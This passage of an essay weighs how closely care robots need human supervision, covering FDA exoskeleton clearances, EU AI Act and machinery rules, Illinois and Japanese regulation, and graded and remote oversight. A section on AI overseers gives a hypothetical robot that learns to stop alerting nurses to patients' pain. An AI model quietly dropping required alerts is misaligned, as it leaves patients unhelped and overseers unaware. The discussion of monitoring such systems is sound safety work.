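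The supervision requirement comes from each device's clearance rather than the general rule on exoskeletons. That rule, the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2015), requires manufacturers to test a device with patients under its proposed conditions of use and to consider the "level of supervision necessary". They must also train clinicians, users and companions to recognise safe places to walk and to use the device's safety features. According to FindLaw's *§ 21.890.3480 Powered lower extremity exoskeleton* (2025), the labelling must describe the conditions of the clinical tests, such as how much supervision or assistance people had.

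The FDA lists safeguards against each risk. For falls, it includes clinical testing, training, labelling and software checks, but not supervision as a separate safeguard. So a manufacturer could in principle seek clearance for use without a companion if it had tested the device safely that way.

### Have later clearances relaxed the rule?

ReWalk still needed a companion more than ten years later. In March 2025, the FDA cleared the ReWalk 7 to allow people with injuries from T7 to L5 to walk at home and in the community under the supervision of a "specially certified" companion (Innolitics' copy of the FDA record, *K241822 · Rewalk Robotics Ltd. Dba Lifeward*, 2025). The 2014 wording was "specially trained", so the condition has not loosened.

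Other clearances have let more people use exoskeletons, but only under supervision. An early clearance for Indego, a rival device, limited its use in rehabilitation institutions to people with spinal injuries from T4 to T6. A later one, which Innolitics also reproduces, extended its use in rehabilitation to people with injuries as high as C7 and to some stroke patients. Outside rehabilitation institutions, users still need a trained companion under the later clearance.

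Stroke patients face stricter conditions. Innolitics' *K190337 · Re Walk Robotics , Ltd* (2019) allows them to use the ReStore only in rehabilitation institutions and with a trained therapist, even though they must already be able to walk at least 1.5 metres with limited help. Innolitics' *K200574 · Ekso Bionics, Inc* (2020) also requires a trained physical therapist for the Ekso exoskeleton. Nobody fell in the two studies of people with brain injuries that supported that clearance, but if therapists were guarding the patients, the studies can't show whether anyone would have fallen without them.

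Innolitics' *K232077 · Wandercraft SAS* (2023) describes a self-balancing exoskeleton with 12 powered joint movements, which the FDA cleared in December 2023 for use in clinical settings only. Although the device balances itself, this clearance did not allow people to use it at home, even with a companion.

The FDA's clearance process may help explain why the condition has lasted. In its letter on the ReWalk 7, the FDA found the device "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market for its stated uses. A manufacturer can rely on that comparison if it keeps an earlier device's companion requirement, but to drop the requirement it would probably need a trial in which paralysed people walked without anyone ready to catch them. Few ethics committees would willingly approve such a trial, so the requirement could remain even if newer exoskeletons became much safer.

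Another, more obvious explanation is that people still fall in exoskeletons, so the FDA has good reason to want somebody nearby.

### What the companion rule does to home use

A person who lives alone can't use ReWalk as the FDA intended unless somebody comes to the house. If her companion has a job and can supervise for only an hour on four evenings a week, she can walk for only those four hours, even if she wants to walk more. The rule also takes up the companion's time. He might enjoy an evening walk with her, but find it harder to stand beside her every time she wants to practise in the kitchen.

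Every participant in the veterans' trial had to have a trained companion, so the trial can't show how much more people would have walked without one, or how many more would have been injured.

The trial also can't show how many people never consider an exoskeleton because they have no companion. A survey of people who were medically suitable but had decided against an exoskeleton could help, if it separated the lack of a companion from cost, discomfort and the time it takes to put the device on.

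FDA clearance also doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching the user. The FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and how they describe it, but it does not send inspectors into people's homes. A user may at first walk only with her husband, a certified companion, beside her, then after a few uneventful months start walking while he is out. Researchers could find out how often this happens by comparing the device's step records with a companion's diary.

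The companion rule is a better guide to supervising exoskeletons than to supervising care robots in general, because it reflects the FDA's concern that users might fall. That concern does little to justify constantly watching a seated patient who is using a hand robot or a resident with a robotic seal.

### What European law expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but those relevant to care robots do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its decisions, and stop it safely. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

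The article does not require the overseer to be in the same room or to watch continuously. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the manufacturer can build some of the safeguards into the machine. The article is stricter about certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU set no similar requirement for robots that handle patients.

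The word "effectively" could still make Article 14 demanding. Remote oversight would hardly be effective if a robot could injure someone within a second, before anyone in another building could stop it. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

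The European Commission's *Article 26* covers "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use a high-risk system. A clinic must assign oversight of a high-risk care robot to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the robot according to the manufacturer's instructions, suspend its use if there is reason to think the robot presents a risk, and keep the robot's automatic logs for at least six months.

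The clinic can otherwise organise its staff as it likes. One therapist could oversee four patients, or review a patient's progress from another building, if the manufacturer's instructions allow it. If the instructions require a therapist to stay beside the patient, a clinic that leaves the patient alone would break Article 26. So a manufacturer can use its instructions to require constant supervision of its own robot, much as the companion requirement does for ReWalk. A cautious manufacturer might do so mainly to avoid blame.

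The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German technology organisation VDE, excludes anyone using an AI system for a "personal non-professional activity". A daughter who buys a robot for her father therefore doesn't have to appoint a trained overseer, but a home-care company that uses the same robot in his flat probably does if the robot is high-risk.

### Which care robots are high-risk, and from when?

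The EU's oversight rules were due to apply to many high-risk AI systems from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The starting date now depends on why a system is classed as high-risk.

| Type of care robot | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
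| Medical device with high-risk AI | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery with high-risk AI | No, but similar design rules will | By 2 August 2028 |
| Robot whose AI recognises emotions | Yes, unless an exception applies | 2 December 2027 |
| Robot that only plays music or gives reminders | Probably not | None |

For medical devices and machinery, AI is generally high-risk only if it is the regulated product itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body must assess the product.

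The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only makes a robot more convenient or improves its performance does not have a safety function. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so even a program that picks the next exercise for a hand robot could count if a fault could make the motor push too hard. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns manufacturers that realistic ways for a product to fail can make its AI high-risk, whatever its stated purpose.

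Robots that read emotions come under the rules eight months earlier. So a therapy robot that judges from a child's face whether she is frightened could need a trained overseer in a clinic from December 2027. A robot that counts how many gestures she copies would not be in this category. The law would treat the two robots differently even if they gave the same lesson and neither could hurt her.

Even in August 2028, many medical robots may stay outside the new rules. A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the rules start can normally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A clinic could therefore have two similar robots in 2029, with Article 14 applying only to the newer design.

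The European Commission can also limit some duties where medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases. It can limit the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, so a manufacturer might follow medical-device rules on design while the clinic still has to appoint a competent overseer.

The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main system and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law. These must reflect Article 14, on designing systems for human oversight, and several duties on manufacturers. They don't have to reflect Article 26, which requires deployers to assign people to oversee the system. A care home might therefore have a robot designed for human oversight but no duty under the AI Act to assign anyone to oversee it, though another law could impose one.

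### Machines that move by themselves

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains the most detailed European rules on supervising robots that move around on their own. It applies from January 2027. A wheeled robot that brings someone a drink may count as machinery. However, the regulation excludes some electrical household appliances, so the manufacturer of a small home robot might argue that its product is exempt.

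The regulation defines supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance", so it doesn't require a person to be constantly present. The supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine, and may remotely only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. She can't use this function to steer the robot's arm or choose what it says.

She can give these orders only when she can see the machine and the area where it is working, directly or through a device such as a camera. This is a sensible precaution in a factory, where she might otherwise start a machine next to somebody, but in a flat it could mean cameras in the kitchen and bedroom. A man who wants a robot so that he can have fewer visitors may find the cameras no better than the visits.

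Under the regulation, a machine that needs a supervisory function must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. This seems to require a working connection rather than constant watching, since the regulation defines the function as surveillance that need not be permanent. A home robot could therefore stop whenever the internet failed. Stopping would be safe for a robot carrying a cup, but much less safe for one halfway through helping somebody out of a chair, unless it could first put the person down.

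The machine's control system must also carry out its safety functions without the supervisor's help, even when it is following a remote order. The machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, pets and obstacles that could be in danger. A care robot can't be fenced off from the person it helps, so it will usually need sensors. The regulation also requires protection against collisions when a robot drives itself to its charger, which a robot like the one in the Marquis home might do while nobody is paying attention.

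A robot under remote control has a "driver" instead of a supervisor. It must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if it receives no confirming signal within a set time. The regulation requires machines that lift people to be designed to prevent a dangerous drop, even if the power fails or the operator stops operating them.

Under the Machinery Regulation, national governments can add their own rules to protect people who use machinery, provided that these don't require changes to the machine that conflict with EU law. A country could therefore probably require a carer to be present when a lifting robot is in use, although the regulation itself doesn't.

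### A talking robot in Illinois

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, forbids AI from giving therapy, even under a therapist's supervision. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

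The Act regulates the service, so it would probably treat a robot that used AI to talk a patient through her depression the same way as a chatbot that did so. Having a therapist present might not make the conversation lawful, because the ban on therapeutic communication has no exception for supervised conversations.

The Act is less likely to cover most of the care robots discussed so far. Reminding a man to eat lunch is not psychotherapy, and neither is exercising a stroke patient's hand. Robots for autistic children are harder to classify. Helping a child practise greetings looks like teaching, but the Act covers services meant to improve behavioural as well as mental health, and a clinic that calls the sessions therapy strengthens the case that the Act applies. The Act also bars licensed professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. A robot like the full DREAM system,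 which estimates a child's engagement and analyses her face, could violate that ban even if a therapist approved every action.

A robot that leads people with dementia through conversation and puzzles is another doubtful case. Its sessions might count as recreation in one care home and as treatment in another, depending partly on what the home claims the robot does. Until courts or regulators decide such cases, a clinic in Illinois would be wise to have the therapist, rather than a robot, talk with patients.

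### Japan's staffing rules

Japan has allowed some care homes to employ fewer people if they use technology to monitor residents, such as sensors that alert staff when somebody gets out of bed. The government counts such equipment as care robots. This policy is nearly the opposite of requiring constant human supervision, because it lets machines do some of the watching.

In April 2021, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare lowered the minimum number of night staff in special nursing homes, including traditional ones, that had monitoring devices for every resident.

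| Residents | Previous minimum at night | Minimum with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 60 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 61 to 80 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 81 to 100 | 4 | 3.2 |

The fractions are averages over the night, but a home with up to 60 residents must have at least one worker there at all times, and a larger home at least two. Even under the old minimum, one person was responsible for dozens of sleeping residents, so it never provided constant supervision.

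The ministry attached conditions to the lower numbers. Every night worker must carry a headset or similar device so that alerts reach someone who can respond. The home must train its staff, check the equipment regularly, give workers proper breaks, and continue to look in on residents who need it. It must also try the arrangement for at least three months. A committee that includes night staff then checks that residents are safe, that care has not got worse, and that the workers' burden has fallen.

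In April 2024, the ministry extended the idea to daytime staffing in another group of facilities, many of them private care homes. These normally need one care or nursing worker for every three residents. Homes that use several kinds of technology and reorganise their work can have 0.9, so the minimum for a home with 90 residents falls from 30 workers to 27. Homes must first run a trial and give the authorities data on the quality of care and the burden on staff.

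These safeguards are sensible because they test the whole arrangement, including whether anyone answers the alarm. But three months in one home is too short to show whether rare injuries, such as broken hips, have become more common. A committee may also find it hard to reject a system that its managers have already paid for. Even if a sensor can detect a resident leaving her bed, that doesn't show that a robot could safely help her out of it.

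### What the ISO standard leaves to people

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but manufacturers often use them to show that a product is safe. The 2014 edition covers mobile robots that do tasks around the home, robots that physically assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, so many rehabilitation robots need other standards. ISO has since worked on a revision that would cover service robots more broadly.

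The 2014 edition sets a fixed order for the manufacturer to follow in dealing with a danger. The manufacturer first tries to remove the danger through design, for example by making the robot lighter or slower. If that isn't enough, it adds protection such as a force limit or an automatic stop. It relies on warnings, instructions and training only for the risk that remains. The standard also treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard, so a manufacturer can't assume that someone will notice when the robot mistakes a person for a piece of furniture.

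Supervision is mostly part of the last step. The manufacturer may tell a care home to keep someone nearby during a transfer from bed to chair, but it should not use that instruction to replace a brake it could have fitted. The standard doesn't set a single level of supervision for all personal care robots. A manufacturer has to work out what danger remains after the design is finished and whether a person could reduce it.

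## How could supervision be matched to the patient and the task?

A clinic or care home could assess the remaining danger for each patient, much as ISO 13482 asks manufacturers to do for each robot. It could then match the initial level of supervision to that danger, and reduce supervision only after the patient passes a test. The readiness checklist in the Swiss stroke trial worked this way, but it covered one robot and a fairly select group of patients. To use graded supervision more widely, staff would need criteria that suit a robotic seal as well as an exoskeleton.

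### What should decide the level

The level of supervision should depend most on how bad the harm could be and how quickly it would happen. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2026), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, point out that monitoring software that misjudges a patient may raise a false alarm or miss a decline in her health. A robot that makes the same mistake can also hurt her by moving towards her or handling her.

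How fast an accident happens matters because a supervisor needs time to prevent it. The Los Angeles Times story about the Marquis family mentions that humanoid robots could trip and fall on people with limited mobility. Someone across the room couldn't stop the fall, so a home would do better to choose a robot that can't topple over. A supervisor can sometimes prevent a very fast accident if she is already holding the patient, as when someone steadies an exoskeleton user.

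Staff should also consider whether the harm a robot might cause can be undone. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that humans should always be able to stop or reverse a care robot's decisions. Staff can usually stop a robot, but they often can't undo what it has already done. A therapist can replace an unsuitable exercise the next day, and a bruise heals, but an older person who breaks a hip may never live at home again. A task that could cause permanent harm therefore justifies more supervision than one equally likely to cause temporary harm.

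Another criterion is whether the patient can stop the robot and call for help, which are separate abilities. A stroke patient might easily press a stop button with her good hand but be unable to explain over the phone what is wrong. Voice commands are a poor safeguard for some people, because the robot may not understand them when they say "stop." *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) describes a prototype tried with five people with dementia, whose speech it frequently failed to recognize.

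How much supervision a robot needs also depends on what happens when it breaks down. In *The use of a humanoid robot for older people with dementia* (2024), a robot called Adam crashed, suffered network delays and showed a blank screen during sessions in aged care. Some residents became confused or anxious, but nobody was harmed, because a talking robot goes quiet when it stops working. If a lifting robot stops halfway, the patient is left hanging in the air. Designers can make a failure less disruptive even for talking robots. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends switching to large on-screen prompts when speech recognition fails.

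The last criterion is whether the human's skill is part of the treatment. A therapist who stops a patient from leaning forward to reach a bottle is improving the exercise, and the patient would lose that help if the therapist left, however safe the robot was. This is a reason to schedule regular sessions with the therapist, but not to have her watch every session.

Staff shouldn't average these criteria into one score. A patient who can press the stop button and phone for help still needs somebody within reach if she might fall.

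### Testing before stepping back

A diagnosis is a poor guide to how much supervision a patient needs. *Robotic systems for upper-limb rehabilitation in multiple sclerosis* cites a study in which stroke patients used a powered robot with minimal supervision. The oldest participants found it hardest to use, but usability was unrelated to severity of impairment. A clinic that used severity to decide who could train alone might therefore choose the wrong people.

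It is better to test the patient with the robot she will use. The supervisor stays in the room but stops helping, and asks the patient to start a session, stop the robot partway through, call for help and get out of the device. The supervisor notes every time she would have had to step in, and repeats the test on another day because a patient with memory problems may have forgotten how to do these tasks.

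Some robots could supply part of the evidence. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot that gives people with dementia graded help with their medication, and lets carers review what it did. If a man has needed more and more prompting over the past month, he probably isn't ready for less supervision.

A test like this can show that a patient knows how to use the robot, but not that serious accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident were 26% per session, she would still complete ten sessions safely about 5% of the time. She would need about 60 safe sessions in a row to rule out a risk above 5% with the same confidence, and a 5% chance of a broken leg per session is still far too high.

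The severity of the possible harm should set a minimum level of supervision. One patient having a good month isn't enough reason to lower it; that would take evidence from many patients, or a safer robot.

### Four cases

The table below shows how the author would apply these criteria. It is not a published scale or clinical guideline, and a therapist who knows the patient might reasonably choose differently.

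| | Walking exoskeleton | Hand-training robot | Robotic pet for a person with dementia | Talking robot for a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm, and how fast | Fall or fracture, within a second or so | Pain or strain, over seconds or minutes | Distress, over minutes | Distress, over minutes; attachment, over weeks |
| Can it be undone? | Often not | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Can the patient stop it and call for help? | Can call, but can't stop a fall | Usually, with the other hand | Perhaps neither | Can walk away, but may not ask for help |
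| If the robot fails | The wearer may fall or get stuck | It should release the hand | It goes still | It goes quiet |
| Is human skill part of the treatment? | Yes, while learning to walk in it | Yes, for correcting movements | Yes, if she needs help to engage with it | Yes, if the aim is to get on with people |
| Starting level | Trained person within arm's reach | Therapist in the room, watching | Carer beside her | Parent or therapist joins in |
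| Condition for reducing it | A tether or new design that has prevented falls in trials | She can put it on, stop it, call for help and exercise correctly, on two days | Several calm sessions, and she can push it away | The child can stop it and fetch an adult, and stays calm |
| Level after that | Trained person in the same room | Alone, with a call button and weekly review | Carer within earshot | Adult within earshot |
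| Event that restores the starting level | A fall or near-fall, new pain, or a change to the device | Pain, a skin mark, new weakness, or a fault she can't clear | Fear, anger, or a marked decline in her condition | Repeated refusal, distress, or a major software change |

The exoskeleton is the only one of the four for which supervision doesn't decrease as the patient improves. She may become very good at walking in it, but skill won't protect her if a motor fails or she trips on a rug. In the United States, she would normally need a trained companion at home anyway.

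The clinician has to check the hand robot as well as the patient. According to the multiple sclerosis review, a robot for minimally supervised use must not move a joint beyond the patient's range or press on fragile skin, and must be easy to clean. If the patient has spasticity, which makes muscles resist being stretched, the robot can also pause when the resistance gets too strong. A patient whose other hand is also badly affected might do every exercise perfectly and still fail the test because she can't reach the stop button.

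The carer stays at first mainly to find out whether the resident likes the robotic pet. A resident with advanced dementia may always need somebody to guide her hand to the fur. The carer should then keep coming because the resident gets nothing from the session without that help, rather than because the pet is dangerous.

The slowest harm to the child may be the hardest to see. Boch and colleagues warn that people can become attached to social robots and be distressed if someone takes the robot away. They consider children especially vulnerable. A therapist watching one session would see only a happy child, but a parent might notice after a month that he no longer wants to play with his sister.

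The same robot can also need different levels of supervision for different people. A 12-year-old who is bored with a talking robot will turn it off and leave, while a four-year-old may sit in front of it crying.

### Watching from somewhere else

Some patients don't need someone in the room but still need some supervision. A person can supervise the robot remotely by watching live video, receiving alerts or reviewing the robot's records later.

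A camera on the robot or in the room can send live video and sound to a supervisor. If she notices a problem, she can speak to the patient or command the robot to stop. If the patient needs physical help, she has to call someone nearby and wait for them to arrive. She can also perceive less than a person in the room. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) notes that most systems for controlling robots remotely provide only sight and sound, often with a fixed or narrow view. A supervisor looking at a patient's face may not see that the patient's foot is caught under a chair.

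Live contact can still do more than guard against accidents. In a University of Nottingham project, volunteers from the charity Age UK Bristol visited older people at home through telepresence robots, which are wheeled devices for video calls. According to ICT&health, they met two or three times a week for six weeks. The volunteers were trained to guide people safely through exercise programmes that a fitness instructor had tailored to each person. The participants became slightly less frail and more confident about going out. ICT&health mentions no comparison group, so the company or the exercise might have helped just as much without a robot.

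Driving a robot over a video link is awkward, and any delay makes it worse. One solution is to let the operator choose the destination and leave the steering to the robot. Ragusa and colleagues describe a telepresence robot that worked this way in a real home, with other means of control as backups.

Alerts take less of the supervisor's time, because she checks on the patient only when she receives one. In the University of New Hampshire's original design for missed medication, the robot would remind the patient several times and then contact a carer. Suppose it gives three reminders five minutes apart and sends the alert five minutes after the last one. If the patient's daughter sees the message ten minutes later and lives 20 minutes away, she arrives 45 minutes after the first reminder. That is soon enough for most missed pills, but too late if her mother is choking.

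Whoever receives an alert also has to take it seriously. If a woman who falls twice a year wore a fall detector that gave one false alarm every two days, her daughter would get about 183 false alarms a year and two real ones, so only about one alert in 90 would be real. After a few months, the daughter might well stop checking right away. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges* recommends recording how often a robot sends alerts, so that its developers can improve it.

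Carers don't necessarily want more alerts. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants wanted the robot to involve a carer in certain situations when a person became disoriented, but without adding to the carer's burden. They found robots that reduced the need for constant supervision more acceptable. One participant liked the idea of a robot that could get someone back to bed at night without waking the carer.

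Reviewing records is slower still. The robot stores a record of each session, which a therapist reads days later, changing the programme if necessary. ElliQ, a companion robot already on the market, can produce a weekly report that users can choose to share with a clinician. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes a pilot of a robot that guides people through therapy exercises at home. The researchers examined whether they could monitor and update the robots remotely, and whether activity records reliably reached secure online storage.

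Care robots have rarely been supervised remotely in routine use. Ragusa and colleagues reviewed 93 systems that connect monitoring with care, of which 16 included a physical robot. Only four of the 93 had reached sustained use, and none of those four included a robot. All four gave information, alerts or advice and left people to act on it. The review provides little evidence about robots like Paro because it excluded robots that weren't part of a wider monitoring system. ElliQ has reached many homes, but its makers don't intend it to diagnose or treat anyone.

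### What went wrong in nine homes

Akinrintoyo and Salomons describe the faults in Co-STAR, the robot that led therapy sessions for people with dementia, and which sessions people missed because of them. These faults show what a remote supervisor might have to deal with, although Co-STAR had no remote operator and the researchers don't report how quickly anyone responded.

One participant, Gideon, used the robot more than anyone else until he unplugged it. The system was then down for two days. Another, Benjamin, managed one session of about 19 minutes, after which the robot kept disconnecting from his home Wi-Fi. His partner encouraged him to continue but had trouble working the tablet.

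Gideon went two days without a quiz and came to no harm. If the robot had been responsible for reporting falls, two days offline would have been far too long, and he might have assumed it was still working. A home that relies on alerts therefore needs a separate alert for when the robot goes offline.

Six of the sessions were missed because people had trouble with the interface, and a remote supervisor might have been able to start those for them. But she could not have plugged Gideon's robot back in, and the fault that disconnected Benjamin's robot might have cut her off too. Any robot that depends on remote supervision has to be safe when the connection fails.

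Anyone running a longer trial should record how long each fault went unnoticed, how long the person who noticed it took to respond, and when the robot worked again. Without these times, a clinic can't tell whether its remote supervision is fast enough to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.

### A stranger in the living room

A remote supervisor who watches for falls can also see the patient getting dressed. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes NEO, 1X's humanoid robot for household chores. NEO can do only basic tasks by itself. For harder ones, the owner schedules a session in which an employee in California controls the robot and sees and hears the home through it.

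NEO's owners can at least choose when a remote operator is watching. An owner who wants the dishes done can put her letters away first and stay out of the kitchen. A patient under constant remote supervision couldn't do that, and she is most likely to fall at the moments when she would least want a stranger watching, such as when she gets out of the bath.

Even modest data collection can put people off. Co-STAR recorded no video and stored its data in the home, but one participant, Julia, worried about privacy and asked, "Is my name going to be everywhere?" She stopped using it. Storing data at home also makes supervision harder, because a therapist elsewhere can't easily check yesterday's session.

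A clinic can reduce the intrusion by collecting only what it needs to detect a particular danger. A bed sensor can detect that someone is getting up, and a thermal sensor can do so without producing a recognisable picture. A camera could stay off until there is an alert, then signal that it is on before the supervisor looks. For a hand robot, a record of movements and forces may be enough.

### Could another AI do the watching?

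Software could do some of the supervising, since it doesn't get bored of checking alerts and records. In 2017, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed that separate AI programs should oversee AI caregivers, meaning any AI, with or without a body, that gives care and appears to have feelings for the person. They wanted AI caregivers to work alongside human carers, not replace them.

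The Etzionis worried most about systems that continue to learn. Suppose a hospital tells a robot to alert a nurse whenever a patient complains of pain. The robot might learn that nurses often don't come, and stop alerting them. An oversight program could compare the complaints the robot heard with the alerts it sent. Another could check whether a robot had passed on private information, find out who received it, and tell the family or the authorities. The Etzionis asked several AI researchers whether a person without such help could work out from the algorithms why a learning system had gone wrong, and all of them thought it was impossible.

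The overseer wouldn't need to be smarter than the robot. An earlier article on the idea, as summarized by the University of Washington (UW CSE, 2016), compared the overseer to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring it protects.

One objection to having a program check the robot is that both may make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses one in 20 episodes of distress. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one episode in 400. But if they use the same camera and learned from the same recordings, both may miss distress in a patient whose face shows little expression after a stroke. If the program misses half of the episodes that the robot misses, one in 40 will go unnoticed, ten times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

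A developer can reduce this problem by giving the overseer different information. A pressure sensor can detect a stuck hand even if the camera can't see it, and a basic timer can alert a nurse when a patient hasn't moved for an hour. These checks are simpler than a second AI system, but they catch only the dangers somebody thought of in advance. A human supervisor may notice others, which is a good reason to keep a person involved even if software does most of the routine checking.

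It is also unclear who would oversee the overseer. The Etzionis admit that they have no new answer, and hope that every such device will have an off-switch that is easy to find. An off-switch helps only if somebody is there to use it, and a person with dementia may not be able to. In the R Street Institute's *Experts*, the policy analyst Caleb Watney suggests making the oversight programs public so that anyone can inspect them. Outsiders might then find a flaw in the code, but they wouldn't know about a problem in a patient's room, such as clothing hanging over the camera.

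### The case for a simple rule

Graded supervision relies on staff to judge patients honestly and to change the level when a patient's condition changes. A simple rule requires much less trust. For example, drivers have to stop at a stop sign even when the road is empty. This wastes a little time, but the police don't have to argue with every driver about whether the road looked clear.

An inspector can check a rule of constant supervision by looking in to see whether somebody is with the patient. To check graded supervision, she has to find out when each resident last took a test, who gave it, whether the result was recorded honestly, and whether anything has changed since. Families can also understand "someone is always with her" and complain when it isn't true. They would find it much harder to challenge a written assessment that their mother is ready for less supervision.

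The danger is greatest in an understaffed home. If two carers call in sick on a Saturday, the manager has a strong reason to decide that a few more residents can manage alone. She can do this honestly, because some cases will be borderline and she can judge each of those residents safe. Reducing supervision saves staff time immediately and restoring it takes more staff time, so supervision will tend to decline, most easily for the residents least able to object.

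This is a serious objection, and a better checklist won't answer it. But an understaffed home can also abuse a simple rule. It can list a carer on the rota as the supervisor while she gives out medicines down the corridor, or it can leave the robot in a cupboard. A lifting robot should stay in the cupboard if nobody is free to stand beside it, but keeping a robotic seal there for the same reason is a waste.

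Regulators could therefore keep a simple rule for the robots that can do the most damage. A trained person would have to be within reach whenever someone walks in an untethered exoskeleton or uses a lifting robot, whatever the home's staffing. Homes would have discretion only over robots whose likely harms are mild and slow, because a manager's bad decision about these would do less damage.

Even then, the person who tests a resident shouldn't be responsible for filling the rota. If a test is out of date, the higher level of supervision should apply automatically. Any carer or relative should be able to restore it immediately, without asking the manager. An inspector could take away a home's discretion if its records were poor, and require someone to be in the room until they improved.
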